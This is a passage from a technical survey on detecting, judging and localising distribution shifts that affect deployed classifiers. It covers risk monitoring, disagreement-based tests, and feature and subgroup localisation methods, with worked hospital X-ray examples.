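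In simulations where only the context had changed, the context-aware test kept its intended false alarm rate, while ordinary two-sample tests raised far too many alarms. A simpler approach, which picks reference inputs to match the target contexts, also handled a one-dimensional context well. However, the context-aware test was more powerful, especially when the target contexts formed two separate groups. The simpler approach compares inputs across the groups, which adds noise.

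Another experiment used the classifier's predictions as the context, with ImageNet photographs in six broad classes. The test then allows the mix of predicted classes to change, but not the appearance of the images within each predicted class. The context-aware test detected changes within one or two classes more reliably than ordinary MMD did. When three or more classes had changed, the two tests were about equally powerful.

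The method cannot assess a context that is missing from the reference data, so a hospital whose reference X-rays are all from summer cannot use it to test winter ones. Even a full year of data contains only one winter, which may have been unusual. The method also assumes that inputs are independent once their contexts are known, so an outbreak that the recorded context does not capture can still cause false alarms. It also tests one batch at a time, so a hospital that ran it every day at the 5% level would again have about 18 false alarms a year.

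## How can a harmful shift be told from a harmless one?

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, define harm in terms of risk, the average of a loss that the user chooses. The loss might be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, which makes the risk the error rate. If R_S is the risk on source data, R_T the risk on target data and ε the increase that the user is willing to tolerate, a shift is harmful when

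R_T > R_S + ε

A two-sample test on the inputs estimates neither of these risks.

### Why the size of a shift is a poor guide

With enough data, a test will detect even a trivial shift. Suppose the average brightness of X-rays rises by 0.01 standard deviations. With a million X-rays in each sample, the difference is about seven times its standard error and the p-value is around 10⁻¹². But a change this small is unlikely to alter many diagnoses.

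A much less visible shift can do serious damage. Suppose intensive-care patients account for 20 of every 1,000 X-rays but for 10 of the 50 cases of pneumonia. The classifier detects 40 of the 50 cases, including eight of the ten in intensive care. After a software update to the unit's portable scanner, the classifier misses all ten, and its overall recall falls from 80% to 64%. Only 2% of the inputs have changed, so no component's cumulative distribution can move by more than 0.02. A single KS test with 1,000 X-rays in each sample needs a gap of 0.061 to raise an alarm. Accuracy falls by only 0.8 points, so a tolerance of five points on accuracy would miss the problem too. The hospital would need to define its loss in terms of missed cases, or monitor intensive care separately.

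Rabanser and colleagues found a large but harmless shift in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. Their source data contained views from 0 to 175 degrees, and their target data contained views from 180 to 355 degrees. The tests detected this shift, but detected none when the researchers mixed the angles at random. The classifier was as accurate on the new views as on the old ones, perhaps because many everyday objects look similar from the front and the back.

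Podkopaev and Ramdas give an artificial example with two well-separated classes. The inputs of each class follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in each coordinate, and the two centres are four standard deviations apart. The share of the first class then falls from 70% to 30%. A test comparing means would usually detect this shift with about 30 inputs in each sample, but the error rate of the best classifier for the source data rises only from 2.1% on the source to 3.0% on the target. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that, for deciding when to raise an alarm, whether a shift is harmful or benign matters more than whether it is a covariate or label shift.

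### Labelling the most unusual inputs

If an expert can label a few target inputs, the analyst has to decide which ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest using a domain classifier, which they have already trained to tell source inputs from target inputs:

1. Rank the target inputs by how confidently the domain classifier assigns them to the target data.
2. Ask the expert to label those at the top of the list.
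3. Compare the deployed model's predictions with these labels.
4. Treat the shift as harmful if the accuracy is below a limit that the user has set.

With this method they judged a moderate change to the MNIST digits harmful. They judged the difference between MNIST's official training and test sets harmless, although the tests detect it easily. They report that a good approximation of the target accuracy took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the sample had inputs. For 10,000 inputs, that means 10 to 100 labels. If the true accuracy is 90%, an estimate from ten random labels has a standard error of 9.5 points, so ten labels can reveal only a very large drop in accuracy.

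The more serious problem is bias. Suppose 10% of the target X-rays come from a new scanner, on which the classifier's accuracy is 60%, and the rest are like the source data, on which it is 95%. The domain classifier ranks the new scanner's images first, so labelling the top-ranked images gives an estimated accuracy of 60%, while the true accuracy on the target data is 91.5%.

The bias can also hide harm. Suppose the new scanner prints a logo on half of its images and blurs the other half. The logo does not affect the diagnosis but is easier to recognise than the blur, which causes errors. The top of the list will consist of images with logos, which the classifier diagnoses correctly, and the analyst will conclude that the shift is harmless. To avoid both mistakes, the analyst can choose inputs at random from every part of the ranking and weight each part's results by its share of the target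 data. This gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy but usually takes more labels.

### Monitoring risk as labels arrive

When labels keep arriving, even late or for only some inputs, the user can track the risk directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method works with any loss that has an upper and a lower limit:

1. From a labelled source sample, compute an upper confidence bound U on the source risk. The chance that the true risk exceeds U is at most δ_S.
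2. After each new target label, compute a lower confidence bound L on the target risk. The chance that any of these bounds is ever above the true risk is at most δ_T.
3. Raise an alarm as soon as L > U + ε.

A false alarm can occur only if one of the bounds is wrong, so the chance of ever raising one is at most δ_S + δ_T, however long the monitoring lasts. The lower bounds use the same kind of mathematics as the betting tests described earlier. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept shift, even if the target distribution keeps changing.

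The drawback is a margin of safety that can hide moderate harm. Suppose the classifier makes errors on 5% of 2,000 source X-rays, the tolerance is five points and δ_S is 2.5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, puts U about three points above the observed error, at 8%. The alarm then requires evidence that the target error is above 13%, so an error rate of 12% will probably never trigger it, even though the increase exceeds the tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to the variance of the loss. For errors this rare, an exact binomial bound adds only about one point.

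A long period of low risk before a harmful shift also delays the alarm. If the target distribution may keep changing, the method tests the running risk, which is the average over all target inputs so far. Suppose the error rate is 5% for the first 1,000 labelled inputs and then jumps to 15%. The running risk does not pass 10% until another 1,000 labels arrive, even if every error rate is known exactly. If the jump comes after 10,000 inputs, it takes another 10,000. One solution, as with the betting tests, is to start a new test at every time point, which controls the average run length instead of the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another detector for harmful shifts, whose expected delay is shorter for larger increases in risk.

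All these methods need labels from a representative set of inputs. If a hospital labels only the X-rays that the classifier flags, the guarantee applies to the risk on those X-rays alone.

### Adding a helper model's labels

Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of true labels needed by using a second model to label the other inputs. This helper can be a larger model or the deployed one. For an error rate, their estimate in each period is

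b + η(a − c)

Here b is the deployed model's true error rate on the labelled inputs. The model's predictions differ from the helper's labels at rate a on the unlabelled inputs and rate c on the labelled ones. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the helper. For example, if b is 9%, a is 12%, c is 10% and η is 1, the estimate is 11%. The correction raises the estimate above b because the labelled sample happened to be a little easier than the unlabelled one.

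A poor helper does not bias the estimate, because its mistakes affect a and c equally on average. The analyst has to choose η before seeing the period's data, and the labelled and unlabelled inputs must come from the same distribution. Under these conditions, the bound on false alarms is the same as for monitoring with labels alone.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The running risk passed the limit at step 600. Monitoring with labels alone raised an alarm at about step 800, and the new method raised one at about step 760.

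They also monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered multiple-choice and other questions. From step 200 they added questions that it could not answer correctly, and the running risk passed the limit at step 280. With labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. The table gives the average alarm step with different helpers, for η = 1 and for a weight that the method learns from earlier data.

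| Helper model | η = 1 | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The best helper therefore saved about 80 true labels, but it had to label thousands of questions itself. These delays also depend on allowing a generous 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. According to an approximate formula in the paper, the delay is proportional to log(1/δ_T), so lowering δ_T from the 20% used in the experiments to 2.5% would make the delay about 2.3 times as long.

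A weak helper can even delay the alarm, because the estimate can fall anywhere between −η and 1 + η, and this wider range loosens the confidence bounds. For a true error rate of 50% and a limit of 42%, with the bounds tuned to each case, the same formula gives a rough estimate of 150 steps before the alarm with labels alone. With η = 1, a perfect helper halves this to about 75. A helper whose apparent errors have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true ones raises it to about 210.

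### Disagreement between equally good models

A concept shift that leaves the input distribution unchanged cannot be detected without target labels, so methods that do not use them need further assumptions. One approach is to look for inputs for which the source data do not determine the correct prediction. If two models fit the source data equally well but give different predictions for a target input, at least one of the predictions is wrong.

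Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turn this idea into a test called Detectron. It trains new classifiers of the same type as the deployed one to match the labels of the training data while disagreeing with the deployed classifier on the target batch:

1. Train a classifier on both goals at once, giving each target input a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the size of the batch. Disagreeing on the whole batch is then worth less than getting one more training example right.
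2. Train further classifiers to disagree on the target inputs where the earlier ones still agree with the deployed model.
3. Record the share of the batch on which at least one new classifier disagrees.
4. Do the same with a batch of unseen source inputs.
5. Raise an alarm if disagreement is significantly higher on the target batch.

For two classes, training a classifier to disagree with the deployed model only requires flipping that model's predictions. With N classes, the loss for a target input is the average of −log(probability) over the N − 1 classes that the deployed model did not choose. Suppose there are three classes and the deployed model predicts the first. If the new classifier assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss is 2.30. If it assigns 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the loss is 0.92. The loss is lowest when it assigns a probability of one half to each of the other two classes.

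Ginsberg and colleagues prove that the test can detect covariate shift when it holds back part of the target batch. In practice, Detectron avoids splitting small batches by training on the whole batch and measuring disagreement on the same inputs. The comparison with a source batch accounts for the resulting overfitting, but the proof does not cover this version.

Detectron needs the training data and new training runs every time it checks a batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that needs neither. The deployed network's last layer produces a probability distribution over its outputs instead of a single set of outputs, and D3M draws alternative sets of predictions from this distribution. It compares each set with the model's usual predictions and keeps the highest disagreement rate for the batch.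 Before deployment, the analyst repeats this on many batches of held-out source data. D3M then flags a target batch if its highest disagreement rate is in, say, the top 10% of the source values.

The comparison used three shifts known to lower accuracy: heart-disease records from different hospitals, the newer CIFAR-10.1 photographs, and Camelyon17's tissue images from different hospitals. The table shows the share of shifted batches that each method flagged at the 10% significance level, for batches of 10 and 50 inputs.

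| Method | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | CIFAR-10.1, 10 | CIFAR-10.1, 50 | Camelyon17, 10 | Camelyon17, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's outputs (BBSD) | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Domain classifier | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Deep kernel | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Detectron | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
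| D3M | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The strongest evidence for using disagreement comes from CIFAR-10.1. With batches of 50, the first three methods raised alarms about as often as they would without a shift, or less often, while Detectron detected the shift 83% of the time. An ordinary ensemble of networks detected it 68% of the time, so a large part of the signal is available without training models to disagree. D3M's results varied widely between runs, and on the heart data with 50 inputs, its average of 0.69 has a standard deviation of 0.33.

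A method that detects most harmful shifts may also raise alarms on harmless ones. To test for this, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little or no performance in later half-year periods, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the target data, performance fell clearly, and all the methods detected the change. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited because it covers only one harmless shift.

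### When disagreement misleads

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues assume that the correct label for each input stays the same and that a model of the chosen type could represent the correct rule. Under these assumptions, if the deployed model's error is higher on the target data than on the source data, some model that fits the source data well must also disagree with the deployed model more often on the target data, because the correct rule is itself such a model.

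Models may disagree about new inputs even when the deployed one is right. In the COIL-100 example, a second classifier might recognise objects by details that are visible only from the front. It would fit the source views but fail on the others, and the resulting disagreement could trigger an alarm even though the deployed classifier was still accurate. Disagreement is evidence that the model's performance has become uncertain, which is weaker than evidence of harm.

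The paper gives a condition under which greater disagreement implies harm, but real shifts cannot meet it. The disagreement rate must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε here is the model's source error and κ is at least the total variation distance between the two input distributions. That distance is the most that the probability of any event can change between the two distributions. Disagreement between two fixed models is one such event, so its rate cannot rise by more than κ.

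D3M can also miss a harmful shift when the deployed model was already inaccurate on source data. If the model is wrong on 10% of source inputs, an equally accurate alternative may disagree with it on up to 20% of them. A shift that creates 15% disagreement on the target data may therefore look normal. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues prove that the test has little power whenever the largest possible disagreement on source data is at least as high as on target data, however many inputs arrive. Training a more accurate model reduces this problem.

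Detectron and D3M also miss a harmful shift when all the models make the same mistake. If a new scanner gives healthy lungs the grey haze that used to indicate pneumonia, every model that fits the source data well will diagnose pneumonia. Because the models agree, neither method is likely to raise an alarm.

### Looking only for more outliers

*Test for Non-negligible Adverse Shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) introduces D-SOS, which gives each input an outlier score and checks whether the target sample contains more outliers than the source sample. It compares the share of each sample that scores above a range of thresholds, with more weight on the highest ones. The null hypothesis is that the target data are no worse than the source data, not that the two are the same. If a hospital starts to receive only clear, typical X-rays, an ordinary two-sample test may raise an alarm, but D-SOS should not.

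The approach assumes that unusual inputs are the ones the model gets wrong. It could fail on COIL-100's new views, which may be unusual but still easy to classify. A score based on the classifier's uncertainty would be a more direct measure of error, but the classifier may be confident and wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that such a test measures outliers instead of the loss the user cares about. They add that its design suits a single check, such as one at the end of the year, rather than continuous monitoring.

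### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. If it stays calibrated after a shift, we can estimate its accuracy on the target data without labels, by averaging its confidence there.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, which proved that accuracy cannot be estimated without assumptions, offers a variant that does not need calibrated probabilities. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs above it equals the source accuracy. The estimated target accuracy is the share of target inputs above the same threshold. For example, if 95% of source predictions are correct and 95% have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 88% of target predictions are above it, the estimated target accuracy is 88%. This works as long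 as the relation between confidence and accuracy is the same in the target data.

Both methods can fail in the earlier example of a scanner that doubles every pixel value, because the estimated accuracy could rise with the classifier's confidence while the true accuracy fell.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues' *Monitoring risks in test-time adaptation* (2025) turns confidence into a continuous monitor, which Zhang and colleagues used for comparison. The monitor treats predictions with low confidence as suspected errors. For an error rate, its lower bound is

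share of target inputs suspected − share of source inputs suspected wrongly

Suppose a monitor flags X-rays on which the classifier has low confidence. It flags 10% of the source X-rays, and the classifier is right on six tenths of those, so 6% of source X-rays are flagged wrongly. If the monitor flags 25% of the target X-rays, the lower bound on the target error is 25% − 6% = 19%. This bound holds if the share of target X-rays flagged wrongly is no more than 6% plus the share that the classifier gets wrong but the monitor doesn't flag. A scanner with lower contrast could break this condition by reducing the classifier's confidence without changing its predictions. The true error might then stay at 5% while the monitor reports at least 19%.

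In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with noisy photographs, the monitor missed a harmful shift. The risk passed the limit at step 600, but the monitor had raised no alarm by the end of the experiment.

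## Which examples and which features have shifted?

An alarm from a two-sample test applies to a whole batch. To find the cause, a hospital needs to know which X-rays make the new batch different from earlier batches or, in tabular data, which columns have changed. Researchers call this step localisation.

### Ranking the examples

The domain-classifier ranking that Rabanser and colleagues used to choose inputs for labelling can also show a user what has changed. Each input's score is the estimated probability that it comes from the target sample. With samples of equal size, the best possible classifier would give an input x the score

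s(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

If an input scores 0.9, similar inputs are nine times as common in the target data as in the source data.

The ranking helped Rabanser and colleagues explain why they had detected a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which should come from the same distribution. Many of the top-ranked images were sixes. They averaged the sixes in each set and subtracted one average from the other, which revealed the differences in slant and shape mentioned earlier. The ranking narrowed the search, but a person had to notice the sixes, and the evidence that they differed came from the pixel-by-pixel KS test described earlier.

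An input can rank high without being unusual. Suppose the prevalence of pneumonia rises from 5% to 10%, nothing else changes, and every X-ray shows clearly whether the patient has the disease. If the source and new samples are the same size, pneumonia X-rays score 0.67 and fill the top of the list, because they are twice as common as before. But a third of them come from the source data, and each new one could have appeared there too.

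The top of the list also doesn't show what has disappeared from the target data. If the target data contain no zeros but are otherwise like MNIST, each remaining digit is only slightly more common than before and scores about 0.53, so the order among them is arbitrary. The missing zeros are at the other end of the list, among the source images that the classifier most confidently assigns to the source.

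When two changes happen together, the one that is easier to recognise can mask the other, as with the logo and the blur in the earlier example. An analyst can remove the inputs that show the obvious change, retrain the classifier and look at the new ranking.

Other detectors compare whole distributions and don't score individual inputs. Rabanser and colleagues tried to assess individual inputs by looking for those whose removal would greatly increase the p-value, but they describe the results as unremarkable.

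### Why separate tests miss a broken correlation

For tables and sensor readings, it is often more useful to know which features have changed. In *Feature Shift Detection*, Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye (2020) consider an attacker who takes over one sensor in a network and replays its readings from an earlier day. The replayed readings have the usual distribution, so a test on that sensor alone does not detect the attack.

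Suppose two temperature sensors, A and B, stand side by side. After rescaling, each sensor's readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. When A reads 1.5, B is normally close to 1.35, with a standard deviation of 0.44. If the attacker replays old readings from B, they no longer depend on A, so when A reads 1.5, B varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Separate KS tests do not detect this change because neither sensor's own distribution has changed.

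Kulinski and colleagues therefore test each feature given all the others. For feature j, the null hypothesis is

q(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) = p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ)

for every value of x₋ⱼ, the list of the other features. This test can detect the replay, but with only two sensors it can't show which one is at fault, because A given B has changed exactly as much as B given A. A third sensor can break the tie.

### A test based on gradients

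Estimating a separate conditional distribution for every feature takes a lot of computing. Kulinski and colleagues avoid this by using the score function, which is the gradient of the log density and has nothing to do with the domain classifier's score. The log of p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) is log p(x) − log p(x₋ⱼ), and the second term does not depend on xⱼ. So

∂ log p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ) / ∂xⱼ = ∂ log p(x) / ∂xⱼ

A single gradient of the joint density gives the conditional slopes for all the features at once. The test then works as follows:

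1. Fit a density model, such as a multivariate normal distribution, to each sample.
2. At points from both samples, compute the gradient of each model's log density.
3. For each feature, average the squared difference between the two gradients.
4. Draw many pairs of mock samples from the pooled data to find out how large these averages get when nothing has changed.
5. Raise an alarm if any feature is significant after a Bonferroni correction, and name the one with the largest average.

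In the example, when A reads 1.5 and B reads 0, the slope for B is about 7.1 under the source model, because a higher reading would be much more probable. Under the target model it is 0, so the squared difference is about 50. If we add a third sensor, C, that has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the others, and the fitted models are exact, the average squared difference is about 39 for B, the replayed sensor, and 10 for each of A and C. All three differences may be significant, but B's is much larger than the other two.

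Kulinski and colleagues simulated 25 sensors in four network layouts and shuffled one sensor's readings to imitate a replay. They measured the strength of that sensor's connection to the others using mutual information, which is zero if the others carry no information about it. If their figures are in nats, a mutual information of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57 between the sensor's readings and the best prediction of them from the other sensors, and 0.01 corresponds to about 0.14.

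The next table compares the gradient test with a slower version that estimates the conditional distributions from nearest neighbours, and with ordinary KS tests. Precision is the share of alarms that correctly identified both an attack and the attacked sensor. Recall is the share of attacks that the method detected and traced to the right sensor.

| Mutual information | Gradient test, precision | Gradient test, recall | Nearest neighbours, precision | Nearest neighbours, recall | KS on each sensor, recall |
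|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The gradient test took 0.044 seconds and the nearest-neighbour version 2.2 seconds. The gradient test did well even though the simulated readings clustered near their two extremes instead of following the normal distribution it assumes.

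Finding several replayed sensors is harder. When three sensors were replayed at a mutual information of 0.2, precision was between 0.71 and 0.74 in three of the layouts and only 0.44 in the fourth. The user also had to specify how many sensors the method should flag.

Kulinski and colleagues tested the method on real data from household energy readings, gas sensors and COVID-19 deaths in ten US states, and most of the problems came from the time order of the readings. With the data in their original order, the test reported an attack every time, because the readings drift naturally. Setting the threshold from blocks of consecutive readings allowed for this drift, but the test then detected only 9% of the attacks on the energy data, 2% on the gas data and none on the COVID-19 data. With the time order shuffled, the same version detected and correctly localised 96% of the attacks on the energy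 data. The method is therefore more promising for comparing two independent samples than for monitoring a data stream.

### Removing features until the samples look alike

Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction*, localise features with a domain classifier instead of a density model. Training the classifier once is not enough. If two shifted columns carry the same information, the classifier can separate the samples with either one and may give the other little weight. Their method, DataFix, removes the features that the classifier relies on and trains it again:

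1. Train a random forest (a large set of decision trees) to tell source rows from target rows, and measure its accuracy on held-out rows.
2. Estimate the total variation distance D between the samples as 2 × accuracy − 1, where accuracy is the average of the rates for source and target rows.
3. Rescale the features' importance scores so that they add up to 1. Starting with the most important, remove features until their combined importance reaches τ × D, but keep any feature whose importance is no higher than average.
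4. Repeat until D is at most 0.02, half of the features have gone, or no feature qualifies for removal.
5. Plot D against the number of features removed, find the point where the curve flattens, and restore the features removed after it.

For example, if the forest is right 75% of the time, D is 0.5. With τ = 0.1, the method removes features that together account for 5% of the importance. As D falls, the method removes fewer features per round, which lowers the risk of discarding unchanged ones.

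Barrabés and colleagues tested DataFix on 12 datasets with between 8 and 198,473 features. They split each dataset at random and altered 5%, 10% or 25% of the features in one half, using changes such as adding noise, reversing values and shuffling columns. They measured success with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. DataFix had the highest median score, even when Kulinski and colleagues' methods received the true number of altered features. Methods that score each feature separately did well when the alteration changed the distributions of individual features, but failed completely when it changed only the correlations between features.

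One alteration shuffled all the chosen columns together, which preserved the relations among them but broke their link to the rest of the table. As with the two sensors, it is then impossible to tell from the data which group of columns changed. Barrabés and colleagues assume that the smaller group changed, and note that the problem has no solution if the groups are the same size.

The stopping rule is not a significance test. The dataset with the most features has only 1,444 rows, so even if its two halves did not differ, the estimate of D would exceed 0.02 by chance roughly a fifth of the time. It makes sense to run a valid two-sample test first and use DataFix only if that test detects a shift.

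### A network trained to localise shifts

DataFix has to train many forests for each pair of samples. *Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) introduces FSL-Net, a network trained in advance on examples in which the shifted features are known. FSL-Net then processes new datasets without retraining.

For each sample, FSL-Net computes a summary of every feature. The summary combines ordinary statistics, such as the mean, standard deviation and a histogram, with the outputs of two smaller networks that process each row and average the results over all rows. These networks let the summary capture relations between features. FSL-Net then takes the squared differences between the two samples' summaries, scales them, and converts them into a probability of shift for each feature. It flags features with a probability above 0.5.

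The researchers trained it on 1,350 datasets, some from the public repository OpenML and some simulated, and altered up to 25% of the features in each. Its mean F-1 score was 0.894, about the same as DataFix's on the same benchmark. Thresholding the differences between the ordinary statistics gave 0.307, while feeding them to the trained prediction network gave 0.710. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to interpret the differences, and the rest came from the summaries of relations between features.

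FSL-Net was about 36 times as fast as DataFix on average. On a table of 1,227 health-related traits from the UK Biobank, DataFix took up to 13 hours and FSL-Net took two minutes. However, FSL-Net was worse at finding subtle changes, such as a small amount of noise or values replaced by predictions from similar rows.

Barrabés and colleagues report that the alterations in the benchmark differ from those in training, but some are very similar. One benchmark alteration shuffles each chosen column, and one training alteration replaces a column with random draws from its source values. Both break correlations in the same way. The results are therefore good evidence that FSL-Net works on new datasets, but weaker evidence that it works on new kinds of shift.

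### When one change spreads to other features

In all these experiments, the researchers altered a minority of features and left the others alone. Real changes often spread. If a hospital starts to treat older patients, blood pressure and kidney function will change along with age. Which features count as shifted then depends on the definition:

| Event | Own distribution changes | Distribution given the other features changes | Fewest features to remove |
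|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed sensor | none | the sensor and those related to it | the sensor |
| Older patients | age and everything related to it | age | age and everything related to it |

The last column corresponds to what DataFix looks for. This approach works for a faulty sensor, because removing that sensor leaves two matching samples. If one sample has older patients, removing age would still leave the differences in blood pressure and kidney function, so DataFix should flag those too. A conditional test should flag only age, as long as the other measurements still relate to age in the same way.

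*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) looks for the smallest set of features that could account for the whole shift. For each candidate set, the method reweights the source rows so that the distribution of those features matches the target. It then chooses the set whose reweighted data are closest to the full target data by estimated KL divergence. In the example, giving more weight to older source patients would also correct the distributions of blood pressure and kidney function, so age would be enough. But the number of candidate sets grows quickly, and a table with 30 columns has 4,525 sets of up to three features.

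According to the paper, no method can recover the cause of a shift from the two samples alone, because infinitely many transformations could turn the source data into the target data. Narrowing them down requires assumptions about what stayed the same or knowledge of the causal structure. For example, the hospital's blood-pressure readings might have risen because the patients are older or because someone recalibrated the monitors.

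### Why pixels are poor features

A column called "age" means the same thing in every row, but a pixel near the centre of a photograph may show a dog's ear in one image and grass in the next. If dogs become more common, thousands of pixels may change slightly, and a list of those pixels would not reveal that dogs were the cause. The averages of MNIST's sixes were informative because the images showed a single digit in roughly the same position. Text has the same problem as photographs, since the twelfth word of one document is unrelated to the twelfth word of another.

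In 2023, Barrabés and colleagues warned that DataFix is designed for tables and would not work optimally on images or text. The later paper nevertheless reports high F-1 scores for both methods on photographs:

| Dataset | DataFix, F-1 | FSL-Net, F-1 | DataFix, mean time | FSL-Net, mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |
| COIL-100 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2.9 hours | 29 minutes |

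These results are consistent with the warning because the researchers altered the same pixel positions across the target images, much as a damaged camera sensor would. Pixel-level localisation is useful for finding that kind of fault, or a logo that always appears in one corner. It gives little information about a change in what the images show.

### Localising in groups and embeddings

For images and text, the analyst can look for groups of similar inputs instead. A hospital might compute an embedding of each X-ray, group the source and target embeddings together into 50 clusters, ignoring which sample each came from, and then compare the share of each sample that falls in each cluster. Suppose one cluster contains 20 of 1,000 source X-rays and 60 of 1,000 target X-rays. A chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.001 for 50 clusters. A radiologist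 can then look at the images in that cluster. This comparison would miss a change inside a cluster whose share stays the same.

A direction in the embedding can reveal a change that affects many clusters slightly. For example, the weights of a linear domain classifier give a direction from source to target. Sorting the images along this direction and viewing those at both ends may suggest what has changed, whereas the individual numbers in an embedding usually have no obvious meaning.

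If the hospital already records groups such as wards, it can test for shift within each one. In the earlier example, intensive care accounted for 20 of every 1,000 X-rays. If the mean of a score shifts by one standard deviation for those patients, the overall mean moves by only 0.02 standard deviations, less than half the standard error with 1,000 X-rays in each sample. Within intensive care, the difference is about three times its standard error, and a test would detect it almost two thirds of the time, even after a correction for ten wards.

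Knowing which groups have grown or shrunk also helps in judging a shift. If only the proportions of the groups change, the change in the model's average loss is

R_T − R_S = Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ) Rₖ

where pₖ and qₖ are group k's shares of the source and target data and Rₖ is the average loss within the group. Suppose the error rate is 3% for outpatients, 6% for inpatients and 20% in intensive care. If ten percentage points of the hospital's X-rays move from outpatients to inpatients, the overall error rate rises by 0.3 points. If they move from outpatients to intensive care, it rises by 1.7 points. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) derives the general result: the effect depends on how far the proportions move, how much the groups' losses differ, and whether the shift favours the groups with higher losses.

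Sometimes nobody knows the relevant group in advance, such as women over 70 whose X-rays come from one clinic. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) presents DiffSub, a method that searches for subgroups in which two populations differ. In simulated data with a known subgroup, DiffSub found it with high precision and good recall once the difference was strong enough. Ordinary subgroup-discovery methods did badly because they are not designed to compare populations. These simulations do not show how well DiffSub would work on hospital records or image embeddings.

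Any such search needs protection against chance findings. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 9,920 subgroups defined by up to three of them, and testing each at the 5% level would produce about 500 false alarms on average if nothing had changed. To guard against this, the analyst can search one part of the data and test the chosen subgroup on the rest, as with learned detectors.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents SHIFT, a method that first tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has suffered a disproportionate loss of performance. If so, it tests which changes in particular variables could explain that loss. Measuring the loss requires labels, so SHIFT is better suited to investigations after an alarm than to routine checks of unlabelled data.

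## What kind of shift is it, and what explains the loss of accuracy?

How to repair a model depends on both which examples or features have changed and what kind of shift has occurred.

### Why the type of shift decides the remedy

Label shift is the easiest to correct, because the hospital can adjust the classifier's outputs without retraining it. Suppose a classifier built on data with a 5% prevalence gives a patient a 30% chance of pneumonia, and prevalence has since risen to 10%. The odds of disease before seeing the X-ray have risen from 1/19 to 1/9, a factor of 2.1. Multiplying the patient's odds of 3/7 by this factor gives odds of about 0.90, or a probability of 47.5%. A hospital that prefers to retrain can double the weight of each sick patient in the source data and slightly lower the weight of each healthy one.

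The same adjustment makes the predictions worse if the real cause is a new scanner that makes healthy lungs look hazy. The classifier's probabilities are already too high in that case, and they inflate the estimate of prevalence, so the adjustment raises them further.

For covariate shift, the remedy depends on how unfamiliar the new inputs are. If they resemble part of the source data, the analyst can retrain with more weight on that part. This helps mainly when the model is too simple for the task. *Entropic Projection Alignment* reports that when only one feature had shifted, further training on unweighted source data worked about as well as weighted training for a flexible model. Unweighted training did little or nothing for a linear model under a harmful shift. If the new inputs are unlike anything in the source data, the hospital has to preprocess the new images to match the old ones,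 or collect and label new examples.

After a concept shift, some of the source labels are wrong for the new task, and reweighting the inputs cannot correct them. The analyst needs new labels, or an extra feature that accounts for the change.

### Separating prevalence shift from covariate shift without labels

Roschewitz and colleagues propose a method for medical images that first detects a shift and then identifies its type:

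1. Run a KS test on the classifier's output for each class, and an MMD permutation test on features from a separate network. Apply a Bonferroni correction to all the p-values, and stop if none is significant.
2. Estimate the new prevalence from the classifier's outputs.
3. Resample the reference images to match this prevalence.
4. Repeat the feature test. If it finds no difference, report a prevalence shift.
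5. If a difference remains, covariate shift is present, so repeat the output tests. If they found a difference before the resampling but not after it, report a mixed shift. Otherwise, report covariate shift alone.

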